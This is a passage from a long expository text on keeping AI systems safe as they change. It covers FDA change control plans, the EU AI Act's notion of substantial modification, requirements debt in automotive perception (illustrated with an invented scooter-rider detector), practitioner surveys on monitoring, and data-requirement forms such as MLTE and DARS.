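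All five changes can be compared with a first assessment, but a general-purpose chat assistant has none. A company that builds a tool for filtering CVs on top of such an assistant clearly changes its purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But if the company gives the assistant to all its employees, personnel staff may start using it to summarise CVs and compare candidates without anyone deciding to deploy a hiring tool. CERRE finds it unclear whether the company has then become a provider. The same doubt arises when an agent, a model that plans and acts by itself, does such work as part of a broader task.

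### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In the US, a maker of medical devices can ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes. The FDA proposed such plans in 2019 for software that learns, but the law that now authorises them covers devices of every type, according to an FDA webinar. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the FDA's current advice for devices with AI. The advice is not binding, and a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

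A plan has three parts, which Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. It states whether software or people will carry them out, how often, and whether they will apply to every device or only at certain hospitals.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It fixes the criteria for acceptance before anyone has seen the results.
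- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

One of the guidance's invented examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The retrained monitor may detect a smaller share of unstable patients than the original, but only within a fixed margin. The guidance leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is two percentage points.

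The maker tests both versions on the same 1,000 episodes. The new version misses 30 that the original caught and catches 25 that it missed, so its rate is 89.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1.95 to +0.95 points. The lower end is within the margin, so if false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker can release the update without another submission. With only 500 episodes and the same proportions, the interval would reach −2.6 points and the update would fail. The plan therefore determines both what the maker may change and how much test data it needs.

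In a variation on the example, the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. To advertise this ability, the maker needs a new submission, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions and doctors respond differently to a forecast than to an alarm.

The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance gives other examples of what a plan does and does not cover. Software that analyses photographs of skin lesions can be extended to more smartphones if their cameras meet specifications in the plan. It needs a new submission before it can use thermal images or give its results directly to patients. Even a listed change can fall outside the plan. In one example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrained the model as intended but had to use a different reference standard, the procedure that determines the right answers in the test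 data. The maker needed fresh approval because the protocol named the old procedure.

The changes in the definition of sepsis resemble that last case. If a plan for a sepsis model specified labels based on the old SOFA score, the model's maker could keep retraining on a definition that doctors had begun to abandon, but would probably need a review to switch to the October 2025 version.

The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, updated it through the planned route. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data had not been used in training. The makers also compared it with the previous version in each subgroup to confirm that it was not meaningfully worse in any of them.

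### Few devices have a plan

In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. The share may be rising. According to IntuitionLabs, the consultancy Innolitics put it at 10.2% of new clearances in 2025, though the two counts may not cover the same devices.

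Some makers of the other 751 devices may not intend to retrain their models, and many submitted their devices before the FDA finished its guidance in December 2024, so the low share does not show that they wanted a plan and failed to get one. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues nevertheless call the low use a possible missed opportunity. They found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, and concluded that an unidentified barrier other than inexperience must hold companies back.

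The guidance names three kinds of change that may suit a plan: better measured performance after retraining, new sources of input such as another model of scanner, and use in a particular group of patients within the approved population. Dabek and colleagues found that about one plan in ten had no list of modifications in its public documents, so a hospital could not learn from those documents what the maker might change. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the list, the protocol, the impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The figures do not show how common each of the three kinds of change is.

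The FDA continues to favour this route. It recently refused a petition to waive its usual review for software that helps doctors find abnormalities in scans, and *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* interprets the refusal as a renewed commitment to the plans.

### Changes nobody foresaw

Both systems let makers avoid a fresh review for changes they planned in advance, but the EU asks for less detail. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model and notes that the AI Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define its planned changes. FDA staff examine a plan before the maker can use it, whereas under the AI Act the vendor of a hiring tool normally carries out its own conformity assessment. The vendor therefore decides which future changes will not require a new assessment,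 although an authority can challenge that decision later.

Neither system deals easily with a change in the world. When the city switches off the lamps above the crossing, the detector starts to miss people, but nobody has modified it, so there is no reason for a new assessment. The carmaker still has to monitor the detector and manage its risks, which should reveal the failure.

Repairing the detector may require fresh approval even though the failure itself did not. If the carmaker had planned to retrain on new images from the same camera, it can add dark images and release the new version once that version passes the agreed tests. If the images are too dark to show people, the carmaker may have to add a thermal camera, which is an unplanned change with new risks, much like the thermal images in the FDA's skin example. Until it completes a new assessment, the carmaker might have to tell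 the city not to rely on the detector after midnight.

Writing down domain assumptions can reduce the number of such surprises, though it doesn't help with assumptions that nobody noticed. For example, a carmaker that has recorded "the street lamps stay on all night" can plan for them going off.

### An approved update that disturbs other systems

CERRE's paper describes a second invented case, in which a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, with more cautious doses for high-risk patients. System C monitors patients on the ward for deterioration, with tighter alarm limits for those A labelled high-risk. System D helps allocate beds, partly based on C's output. Each system has passed its own assessment.

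The vendor of A now recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so A probably needs no new assessment. But the update also changes what "high-risk" means for B and C, whose vendors validated them with A's old scores.

In an invented example, the old version of A labels 3,000 of 10,000 patients a year high-risk, and the new version labels 2,000, all of them among those 3,000. Of all 10,000 patients, 700 deteriorate on the ward. C warns of 90% of these cases under its tight limits and 75% under its loose ones.

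| Group of patients | Who deteriorate | Warnings before the update | Warnings after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk in both versions | 400 | 360 | 360 |
| High-risk only in the old version | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Low-risk in both versions | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Total | 700 | 600 (85.7%) | 585 (83.6%) |

If C must warn of at least 85% of cases, it met that requirement before the update and fails it afterwards, although nobody has changed C. In Zave and Jackson's terms, C's domain assumptions included the way A sorted patients. The update improved A but caused a distribution shift for C. The 1,000 patients who moved to the looser limits probably cause fewer false alarms now, so the hospital might prefer the new arrangement, but nobody has decided to adopt it.

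The definition of a substantial modification offers little help because it applies to one system at a time. A's change was planned, and C has not changed. CERRE asks where the modification lies when a risk arises from the combination of systems, and who should be responsible for it. The vendors of B and C might rely on the Act's rule that suppliers of components must agree in writing to share necessary information. That rule covers systems "used in or integrated into" a high-risk system, so it could cover A. But CERRE finds that the Act gives little guidance on how companies in such a chain should notify each other of changes.

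An FDA-style plan would require the vendor to consider telling users, but the people who need the message could still miss it. Of the plans in which Dabek and colleagues found a notification method, 70% called for changes to labels or instructions, and only 30% called for written messages sent directly to users. The vendor of C and the nurses who answer its alarms may never see a new paragraph in A's manual.

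The hospital is best placed to notice the problem because only it sees all four systems. Before installing the update, it could run both versions of A on last year's patients and count how many change groups. If 1,000 of 10,000 patients do, the hospital has reason to ask the vendors of B and C whether their tests still apply.

### Broad plans and narrow plans

A broad plan reduces the number of reviews, but it requires the regulator to approve versions that do not yet exist. If a plan lists three changes that the maker can adopt independently, the device can take 2³ = 8 forms. With ten changes it can take 1,024, and nobody will test them all beforehand. The FDA therefore recommends a limited number of specific changes, although more thorough testing can support a longer list. An ambitious plan is also risky for the maker, because if the maker cannot resolve the FDA's objections, the agency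 may authorise the device only after the maker withdraws the plan.

Narrow plans are easier to check but cover few updates, so a maker that has planned for one new scanner has to return to the regulator for the next. CERRE warns that if too many updates count as substantial, companies will put off improvements to avoid a new assessment. The argument would serve Apple's and Microsoft's interests, but the concern is reasonable because an unchanged model can also become less safe, as the clinical models that Kopanitsa followed did.

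A plan can permit a broad range of changes while setting strict requirements for the results. The vendor of the hiring tool could permit any retraining on applications of the same kind, and any scoring weights within a tested range. Each new version would then have to rank applicants at least as accurately as the original, and keep the gap between the shares of men and women on the shortlist below two percentage points. This plan would allow most routine retraining but reject the weights that widened the gap to six points. It would not protect older applicants unless the vendor also measured their results, so the range of changes a plan permits should depend on how much its tests cover.

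Strict limits can still fail if each version is compared only with the one before it. Suppose the intensive-care monitor loses one percentage point of detection with every update. Each loss is within the two-point margin, but after five updates the monitor detects 85% of episodes instead of 90%. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers to compare a new version with both the original device and the latest one, which would stop the third update because the total loss would be three points. A competitor that seeks clearance because its device is equivalent to an existing one must likewise compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, without any changes later made under a plan.

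The AI Act has no explicit rule of this kind. CERRE suggests that the authorities could periodically check whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, though it notes that this would add to companies' work. Much of that work would be easy if the provider had kept the original model and its test data, because the provider could then run the old and new versions side by side.

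## Why changes get lost between stages

A company that retrains a model knows it has changed something, even if it is unsure whether the change needs approval. Other changes start outside the company, such as on the street. Nobody announces them, and the company records them one at a time or not at all.

### One change and eight records

Electric scooters were rare when the carmaker collected its first images, so nobody had to decide whether their riders counted as pedestrians. Real developers were also slow to build detectors for scooter riders. Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021) presented one in *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* and knew of no earlier one, although scooters were already common in major cities. Their system uses one network to find people and another to sort them into riders and pedestrians. The second network had a recall above 0.9, but the whole system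 found only about three quarters of the riders, so the first network probably missed many of them. A year later, *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (2022) still reported little work on the problem, and none that its researchers knew of on partly hidden riders. They had to create their own test set.

Suppose the safety team now decides that riders count as pedestrians. The earlier example fixed their share of all pedestrians at 5%, but on real streets it would grow gradually. If the detector finds 96.2% of people on foot and 40% of riders, and riders make up a share s of the total, the overall rate in per cent is

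96.2(1 − s) + 40s = 96.2 − 56.2s

The rate drops below 95% once the share s exceeds about 2.1%. If s starts at 0.5% and doubles every year, the detector stops meeting its requirement shortly after the end of the second year. The detector still scores 96.2% on the old test set, because that set has no boxes around riders.

The decision affects at least eight records, including the safety argument, in which the carmaker sets out its evidence that the car is safe enough to sell. The owners in the table are invented.

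| Record | Owner | What must change | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Safety team | Scooter riders join the list of road users | Nobody else has a reason to change anything |
| Collection plan | Data team | More images of riders, at different speeds and hours | The model sees too few riders to learn from |
| Labelling guide | Annotation supplier | A rule on riders, and on whether the box includes the scooter | Labellers decide case by case |
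| Old labels | Data team | Boxes around riders in existing images | Training treats those riders as background |
| Test set | Test team | Boxes around riders, and enough riders to measure a rate | The detector passes while it misses most riders |
| Confidence threshold | Model supplier | A new setting after retraining | The car ignores riders or brakes too often |
| Monitor | Operations team | A separate count of riders found and missed | The misses disappear in the average |
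| Safety argument | Safety team | New hazards and new test results | The evidence covers only people on foot |

Adding riders to the definition of "pedestrian" broke an unwritten domain assumption that pedestrians move slowly, so the safety argument needs more than a new detection rate. A car travelling at 50 km/h, with the braking assumed earlier, takes about 2.2 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking at 5 km/h covers about 3 metres, and a rider at 20 km/h covers more than 12. If engineers designed the car to react only to people within 4 metres of its path, it could detect every rider and still brake too late for some of them.

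Updating only some of the records can do harm. Suppose the data team adds boxes around riders to the training images, but nobody tells the test team. The test set has 10,000 people on foot, all with boxes, and 500 riders without them. The old and retrained detectors both find 9,620 of the people on foot and make 300 marks on objects such as signs. The old detector also marks 200 riders, and the retrained one marks 425. Because the riders have no boxes in the test set, these marks count as errors, so the retrained detector is scored with 725 false detections and the old one with 500, even though the retrained detector finds more riders.

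| Detector | Recall, old labels | Precision, old labels | Recall, new labels | Precision, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 96.2% | 95.1% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| Retrained | 96.2% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 97.1% |

The retrained detector looks worse under the old labels because every rider it finds counts as a false alarm. If the carmaker requires 94% precision, the test team will reject the better detector, or the model supplier will raise the confidence threshold until it passes. With a higher threshold, the detector will miss more riders and more people on foot.

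A complete update is also less likely than an update to any one record. If each of the eight records has a 90% chance of being updated, and the updates are independent, all eight will be updated in 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%, of cases. To raise that figure to 95%, the carmaker would need to update each record 99.4% of the time.

### Where the change stops

The table lists six owners, two of which are other companies. Each can do its job properly and still leave the riders out. The annotation supplier follows the guide that the carmaker approved. The model supplier delivers the recall its contract requires, measured on the test set it received. The operations team sees a steady average. Nobody is responsible for carrying the decision from one record to the next. Where a contract fixes the old rule, the carmaker also has to negotiate a change first.

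The records also change at different speeds. Labellers can adopt a new rule within days, but images of riders in winter can only be collected in winter. If the carmaker releases a new model every month and revises its safety argument once a year, the argument describes the model on the road for only one month a year.

Some requirements exist only in the data. If the data leads a system to ignore scooter riders but nobody wrote that down as a requirement, an engineer who searches the written requirements for "scooter" finds nothing to correct.

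Even if somebody updates every record, the model itself makes it hard to confine the change. In a 2015 Google paper, *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued that learned models mix their inputs together, so that no input is really independent of the others. If the values of one input change, training may give different weights to all the rest. They called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and applied it to settings, sampling methods and thresholds as well as inputs.

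Adding 20,000 images of riders can therefore change how the detector treats cyclists and people on foot. A programmer who adds a rule to ordinary software can often show which functions it affects and retest only those. The carmaker can't narrow its retesting this way. The model updates described earlier turned between 2% and 28% of cases from right to wrong, and researchers found no reliable way to predict which cases those would be.

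Sculley and colleagues also described how changes spread beyond the model. An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who maintain the model. Suppose another team at the carmaker uses the detector's logs to estimate how many people walk past each school. When the detector starts to mark riders, the estimates rise even though the number of walkers hasn't. The detector's owners can't warn that team because they don't know it uses the logs. Even correcting an input without telling anyone can make a model's results worse if the model has learned to compensate for a small, constant error in that input, much as the recalibrated risk score disturbed the hospital's ward monitor.

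In another of their examples, a company introduces new product numbers but keeps the old ones as inputs to a model. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, although the model still relies on them for some products. Compilers can trace which parts of the code depend on each other, but Sculley and colleagues found that comparable tools for data were far less common.

Sculley and colleagues warned that adding a small second model to correct the first, instead of retraining it, makes the first harder to improve, because the second has learned to correct the first model's particular errors. The two-stage system that Apurv and colleagues built has a similar weakness. If someone replaces the network that finds people with one that draws tighter boxes, the scooter may be cut out of the image passed to the network that recognises riders.

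The paper draws on its authors' experience at Google and contains no measurements of how often these problems occur. It uses a metaphor from finance to make engineers aware of the consequences.

### Requirements debt in car perception

Ward Cunningham introduced the term "technical debt" in 1992 to describe how shortcuts that speed up building software add work to every later change. *Towards a Holistic Definition of Requirements Debt* (Lenarduzzi and Fucci, 2019) applied the idea to requirements. It started from an existing definition of requirements debt as the distance between the best specification and the system as built, given the domain assumptions, and extended it to include mistakes made before building starts. Under the extended definition, debt arises when developers overlook what users need, when they write a need down ambiguously, and when the system no longer matches the requirement.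 The scooter riders are an example of the last case, because the detector stayed the same after the requirement changed.

In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) looked for requirements debt in the car industry. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 16 people from 13 companies and three research institutes for about an hour each. They asked which requirements were changing, what made this difficult, and what the causes and consequences were. They then marked and sorted more than 800 passages in the transcripts, which produced a long list of named types of debt. The table gives five of the main ones.

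| Type of debt | What happens | What an interviewee described |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic drift | The written requirement no longer matches what the model does | Systems must now predict where an object will be, as well as track it |
| Validation backlog | Updates arrive faster than anyone can test them | The same hardware can behave differently after a software update |
| Calibration debt | A sensor changes, but the software that combines the sensors keeps its old settings | Cars are getting new cameras, laser scanners and thermal sensors |
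| Safety assurance lag | The risk analysis falls behind the system | New tools and methods give different risk scores, so testing has to adapt |
| Compliance debt | Versions for different markets follow different rules without a common record | Tests once came only from Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, but now vary by country |

All five problems could affect the scooter riders. The detector's written requirement covers "pedestrians", but the retrained model also marks riders (semantic drift). The carmaker releases that model before finishing the road tests (validation backlog). It adds a radar to measure the riders' speed but keeps the old settings for combining radar and camera (calibration debt). The safety argument is still based on walking pace (safety assurance lag). If one country classifies riders as pedestrians and another as cyclists, the carmaker needs two sets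 of requirements and may update only one (compliance debt).

### How strong the evidence is

The interviews support the claim that requirements for these systems keep changing, but they give weaker support to the claim that the changes cause debt. In most of the published quotations, people describe a change, and Saeeda and Abraham add that documents or tests then fall behind. The interviewee who explained that perception systems must predict movement did not mention an outdated specification in the quoted passage. The quotation for "verification debt" is "You move from binaries into quantum in the future", which concerns computers that no carmaker yet puts in its cars. The researchers say that participants did describe delayed tests, gaps in documents and missing links between records, and that they based the types of debt on these descriptions. But readers need to see more of those passages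 to judge whether the changes caused these problems.

Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and reached a kappa of 0.8. This good agreement shows only that they applied the categories consistently. They could agree that a passage belongs under "safety assurance lag" without knowing whether any safety analysis was late.

The study did not count outdated requirements, measure hours of rework, or compare projects with much debt to projects with little. Its claim that debt leads to more false alarms and missed objects is therefore a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by counting how many of each detector's requirements no longer match the current model, then checking whether the detectors with more mismatches later fail more often.

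The sample is also narrow. The list of interviewees names 13 practitioners at 11 companies, with Volvo and Zenseact each appearing twice. Most work in or near the Swedish car industry, where Saeeda also led the annotation study described earlier. Both studies found that documents and training lag behind changes, but they don't confirm this independently because they share a lead researcher and cover much the same industry.

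A larger comparison suggests that machine-learning projects accumulate more of some kind of debt. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 318 machine-learning code repositories and 318 others. That study counted comments in which programmers admitted that their code was temporary or inadequate, and found that they were twice as dense in the machine-learning code. Programmers on the machine-learning projects added such debt 140 times faster but also removed it 3.7 times faster. These figures concern code, not requirements, and include only problems that somebody had noticed, so they omit needs that everyone overlooked.

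### Does "debt" mean more than out-of-date documents?

The term "requirements debt" adds something to "out-of-date documents" if delay makes the repair more expensive. Financial debt has a principal, the sum borrowed, and interest, which grows with time. Lenarduzzi and Fucci apply both terms to requirements. In their account, the principal is the cost of fixing the problem, the interest is the extra cost of leaving it, and a team should repay the debt when the principal is less than the total interest.

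Adding a rule on scooter riders to the labelling guide takes perhaps a day. If the carmaker labels 100,000 new images a month, and checking one for missing riders later takes 20 seconds, every month of delay adds about 560 hours of checking. An old slide presentation that nobody uses is just as outdated, but leaving it alone adds no work. A company with limited time should therefore update the guide first, because the checking builds up like interest on a debt.

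Companies rarely have the numbers for this calculation. *An initial Theory to Understand and Manage Requirements Engineering Debt in Practice* (Frattini, Fucci and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 69 practitioners, mostly in South America and Europe, about software in general. Of these, 34% said they explicitly detect such debt, 22% said they track it, 13% said they measure it, and 17% said they calculate what they gain by taking it on. The researchers had planned to ask about principal and interest but left this out because their preliminary interviews suggested that hardly anyone could put figures on them. Principal and interest are the most useful part of the metaphor, but they have the least evidence behind them.

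The metaphor is also misleading when nobody chose to borrow. Frattini and colleagues' interviewees thought that most requirements debt builds up unintentionally, for example because a team consults too few of the people affected. Nobody at the carmaker, for instance, decided to save money by ignoring riders. But one respondent described teams that knowingly cut corners to deliver sooner.

Saeeda and Abraham argue that debt arises because data and models change faster than people can revise requirements, not only because of negligence or poor documentation. They call it a by-product of innovation rather than a management failure.

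Suppose the carmaker releases 12 versions of the detector a year, and the validation team needs five weeks to test each one and update its documents. That makes 60 weeks of work a year, so the team falls eight weeks further behind every year. After three years it is nearly five versions late, even if everyone works carefully. Telling people to keep better records would not help, though it would if carelessness were the cause. Speed therefore explains why the documents are out of date, rather than just restating that they are, and a company could test this explanation by comparing how fast work arrives with how fast its staff complete it.

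But the same arithmetic is a reason to doubt that management is blameless. With ten releases a year, the team would need 50 weeks to validate them and could keep up. The carmaker could also hire testers or automate some tests. Releasing faster than anyone can validate is a decision, though perhaps no single manager made it. Practitioners also understandably prefer explanations in which the delay is nobody's fault.

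Changes can also get lost because ownership is divided, even when the stages move at similar speeds. The labelling guide and the test set can both change within a week, but the retrained detector failed its test because nobody told the test team about the new rule. More time would not have helped. Saeeda and Abraham mention divided ownership, along with slow communication and unclear responsibility. Faster testing shortens a backlog, but someone still has to tell the test team that the rule has changed.

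### Who looks after requirements

A broader survey shows how common some of these conditions were outside the car industry. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Alves, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) reports complete answers from 188 practitioners in 25 countries, collected between January and April 2022. Respondents could choose several answers to each question.

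| Question | Most common answers | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles requirements? | Project leaders 56%, data scientists 55% | Business analysts 30%, requirements engineers 11% |
| How do you document them? | Notebooks 37%, user stories 36% | Requirements lists 30%, not at all 17% |
| What is hardest? | Managing customers' expectations 67%, aligning requirements with data 57% | Resolving conflicts 39%, managing changing requirements 36%, selecting measures 34% |

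A notebook is a file that combines code, its results and written notes. It suits a data scientist who is trying out models, because the reasons for a choice are recorded next to the experiment. It is less suited to recording a change in requirements. If a data scientist records the decision to leave out scooter riders only in a notebook, the annotation supplier will probably never see it. The 17% who reported no documentation may not record such decisions at all.

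Changing requirements ranked fourth among the difficulties, but this ranking may understate their importance. The 57% who struggled to align requirements with data were describing a closely related problem, since a requirement and its data often stop matching when one of them changes. People may also not notice when a change is lost, in which case they could not report it in a survey.

The percentages are less exact than the reported margins of about a quarter of a percentage point suggest. Those margins describe the average of 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the data. With about 170 answers to a question, sampling error alone is roughly seven points either way. The researchers also recruited respondents through their contacts and social media. *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil* (Alves, Villamizar and colleagues, 2024) reports that 72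 of the 188 worked in Brazil. Data scientists were the largest group and may have overstated their own part in requirements, while only two respondents called themselves requirements engineers. Sampling error can't explain the large lead of project leaders and data scientists over requirements engineers, but the order of notebooks and user stories could easily be due to chance.

Changes in the law do not seem to reach projects reliably either. For *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 professionals, mainly in Germany, about the EU's AI Act. They found that organisations often lacked a structured way to pass legal updates on to projects or to keep requirements linked to evidence. Four in ten survey respondents relied on checklists, tables or wikis, and none had automated the collection of evidence. Only one reported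 that their organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. People from industry said they worked on the Act when they had time. The survey is too small to show how common these problems are, and its respondents were probably more interested in the Act than most, so other organisations may be less prepared.

### How many deployed models anyone monitors

Monitoring is the last chance to notice a change that got lost during development. *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) analyses the answers about this stage from the survey of 188 practitioners. 160 people answered a question about what percentage of deployed projects had their models monitored.

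| Share of deployed projects with monitoring | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Under 20% | 33% |
| 20–40% | 21% |
| 40–60% | 19% |
| 60–80% | 8% |
| 80–100% | 19% |

Taking the middle of each range gives an average of about 42%. The figure is rough because a respondent who had worked on two projects counts as much as one who had worked on fifty, and several respondents may have described the same project. It still suggests that most deployed models in these practitioners' experience went unmonitored.

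Monitoring might not have revealed the scooter riders. About 63% of respondents monitored inputs and outputs, and 62% monitored outputs and decisions, but only 13% monitored fairness, which requires separate results for different groups of people. Inputs and outputs do not reveal missed riders until somebody labels the recordings under the new rule.

About 71% also reported that their organisation did not follow MLOps, a set of practices for automating how teams release, monitor and retrain models. Without this automation, someone has to remember to update each threshold or monitor.

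In a newer survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), 77% of 91 practitioners in 11 countries said they monitored systems in production. This is more favourable than the older result, but it does not show that monitoring has become more common since 2022, because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who monitors one system out of ten would answer yes in the newer survey but fall into one of the two lowest groups in the older one. The samples also differ, and more than a third of the newer survey's respondents lived in Pakistan.

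About three quarters of those who monitored their systems had run into problems in operation, compared with roughly half of those who did not. Those who did not monitor may have had fewer problems, or may have failed to notice them. Some people probably also started monitoring because something had gone wrong.

Respondents had trouble setting alert thresholds and complained of false alarms. When Naveed and colleagues asked what should improve, 19% of all choices went to automatic set-up of monitors and 12% to links between business goals, requirements and the measures being monitored. Without those links, an alarm about scooter riders reaches the operations team, which owns only one of the eight records that have to change.

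## Methods for keeping requirements, data and models in step

Researchers have proposed four ways to keep teams from missing each other's changes: forms to fill in before collecting or labelling data, requirements written as tests that run on every model version, requirements that state how they may change, and records that link each requirement to its data, labelling guide and model.

### Forms for data and labels

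Dey (2022), in *Evidence-driven Data Requirements Engineering*, proposed a framework for stating what data a safety-critical system needs and judging whether the data are good enough. Dey and Seok-Won Lee also designed a form for single data requirements, which Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, reproduce. A team lists the system's goals and risks, derives a data requirement from one of them, decides what to measure in the data, and sets the result it will accept. The form also has two kinds of link. A vertical trace leads to the goal or risk behind the requirement, and a horizontal trace leads to related items about the data. The carmaker might fill it in like this:

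| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type and number | Representativeness, D-17 |
| Description | Training images show scooter riders in all light and weather within the operating domain |
| Evidence | Number of different riders in each combination of light and weather |
| Acceptance criteria | At least 200 different riders in each combination |
| Horizontal trace | Labelling rule L-9, on whether the box includes the scooter |
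| Vertical trace | Requirement R-1: find at least 95% of pedestrians, including scooter riders |

If the safety team changes R-1 again, an engineer can search the vertical traces for "R-1" and find every data requirement that depends on it.

The entry counts riders rather than images because a camera that records 25 images a second can produce 100,000 images of one rider in 67 minutes. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a real requirement that could likewise be met with near-duplicates. The project was to build a model that judges how urgently patients need care from what they write in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, and its specification asked for a million example sentences. A program generated them in 130 seconds by adding different openings and endings to a small stock of phrases, but the result failed four of the nine quality checks in the same specification. The decisive check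 required 3,000 different phrases written by a person, and the project had 165.

Some acceptance criteria still depend on judgement, such as whether the riders vary enough. Dey combines experts' opinions with Dempster–Shafer theory, which allows each expert to leave part of the question open. Suppose one engineer assigns 0.6 to "varied enough", 0.1 to "not varied enough" and 0.3 to "don't know", while another assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The combined support for "varied enough" adds up the pairs of opinions that favour it and divides by the share of pairs that do not contradict each other:

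(0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.63 / 0.83 ≈ 0.76

The result is higher than either engineer's own figure, which is reasonable if they judged independently but too high if both looked at the same 50 images.

Other forms cover the whole model. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2023) introduced MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation), a process and software package from the US Army and Carnegie Mellon University. MLTE's *Negotiation Card* records what the model's developers and its future users have agreed: the system's goals, the harm that false alarms and misses would do, the data and labels, the computing resources, and the requirements that the rest of the system places on the model. Each of these requirements describes a scenario. For the detector, an image of a scooter rider (the stimulus) arrives from the front camera (the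 source) on a town street at night (the environment). The detector marks the rider (the response) and must do so for at least 95% of riders (the response measure). A number links the scenario to its tests.

In MLTE, the two sides first agree on the card, and the developers then train a model and test it against the card. If the model fails, they check whether the card needs revising. A change that no test detects does not prompt this check.

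### A form for labelling rules

DARS adapts the MLTE card to labelling. The carmaker, its data team and the labelling company fill in the card's six fields together for each dataset. Peng and colleagues give an example for an emergency braking system in cities.

| Field | Part of the example |
|---|---|
| System and model objectives | Missing any road user within 50 metres is a safety failure |
| Operational context and representation plan | Dense city centres; at least 15% e-scooter users, 10% wheelchair users and 5% children |
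| Ethical and legal constraints | Blurred faces and number plates before labellers see the images |
| Tooling, taxonomy and hand-off | People pushing a bike or scooter are pedestrians; people riding one are riders |
| Quality assurance and feedback | A weekly audit of 10% of the delivered images; labels on more than 99% of road users |
| Guideline governance | Approval of every change by the head of the data team; a version number on every batch |

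The team then writes each rule in a fixed pattern: when something appears in a given setting, the labeller shall take a given action. Standard rules cover ordinary cases, edge-case rules cover rare or ambiguous ones, and exception rules cover images that labellers should set aside. For example, when a pedestrian's legs are hidden, the labeller draws the box around the whole estimated body, including the feet, because the software needs the position of the feet to predict where the person will go. Each rule also includes its reason, a test of whether labellers have followed it, and the card field it comes from.

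These fields address several complaints from labellers and their clients. A labeller who knows why the feet matter can handle a case that the rule does not cover. The version number on each batch would have helped the head of research who couldn't tell which annotations had caused which problem. Because the example keeps pedestrians and riders in separate classes, the carmaker could start to count riders as pedestrians without relabelling anything.

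The numbers on the card still need care. A week's delivery is 1,000 images, so the audit covers 100. If these contain 300 road users, the auditors must find no missing labels to be 95% confident that more than 99% of road users are labelled. The quotas help with training but distort test results. With the earlier rates of 96.2% for people on foot and 40% for riders, the detector would score 87.8% on a test set with 15% riders, but 93.4% on streets with 5% riders.

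To evaluate DARS, Peng and colleagues filled in the forms for the braking example, which they had simplified from a real project. They also compared the forms with 18 types of labelling error and their 44 root causes from an earlier study that Saeeda led. The card addressed 29 of the causes and the individual rules addressed 18, with some overlap. The forms addressed at least one cause of every type of error.

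This comparison shows that the forms have a place for most of the relevant decisions. It can't show that people using them make better decisions or fewer errors, because no labeller used the forms in the evaluation. The researchers judged their own forms against a list that one of them had helped compile, and both the list and the example come from the car industry. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping may be biased, and they plan workshops and trials with companies. So far they report informal positive feedback from partners.

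*Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems*, by Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues (2025), presents a method to help people without machine-learning expertise choose a dataset. The method arranges data requirements in a diagram of goals for quantity, quality, management and ethics, and adjusts their importance to suit the type of problem. The paper supports the method with two worked examples.

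The main weakness of all these forms is that they do not change until somebody reopens them. Links written by hand also contain mistakes. In one place, the DARS paper cites its wheelchair rule as "Exception-3", but that number belongs to a different rule in the paper's list.

### Requirements that run as tests

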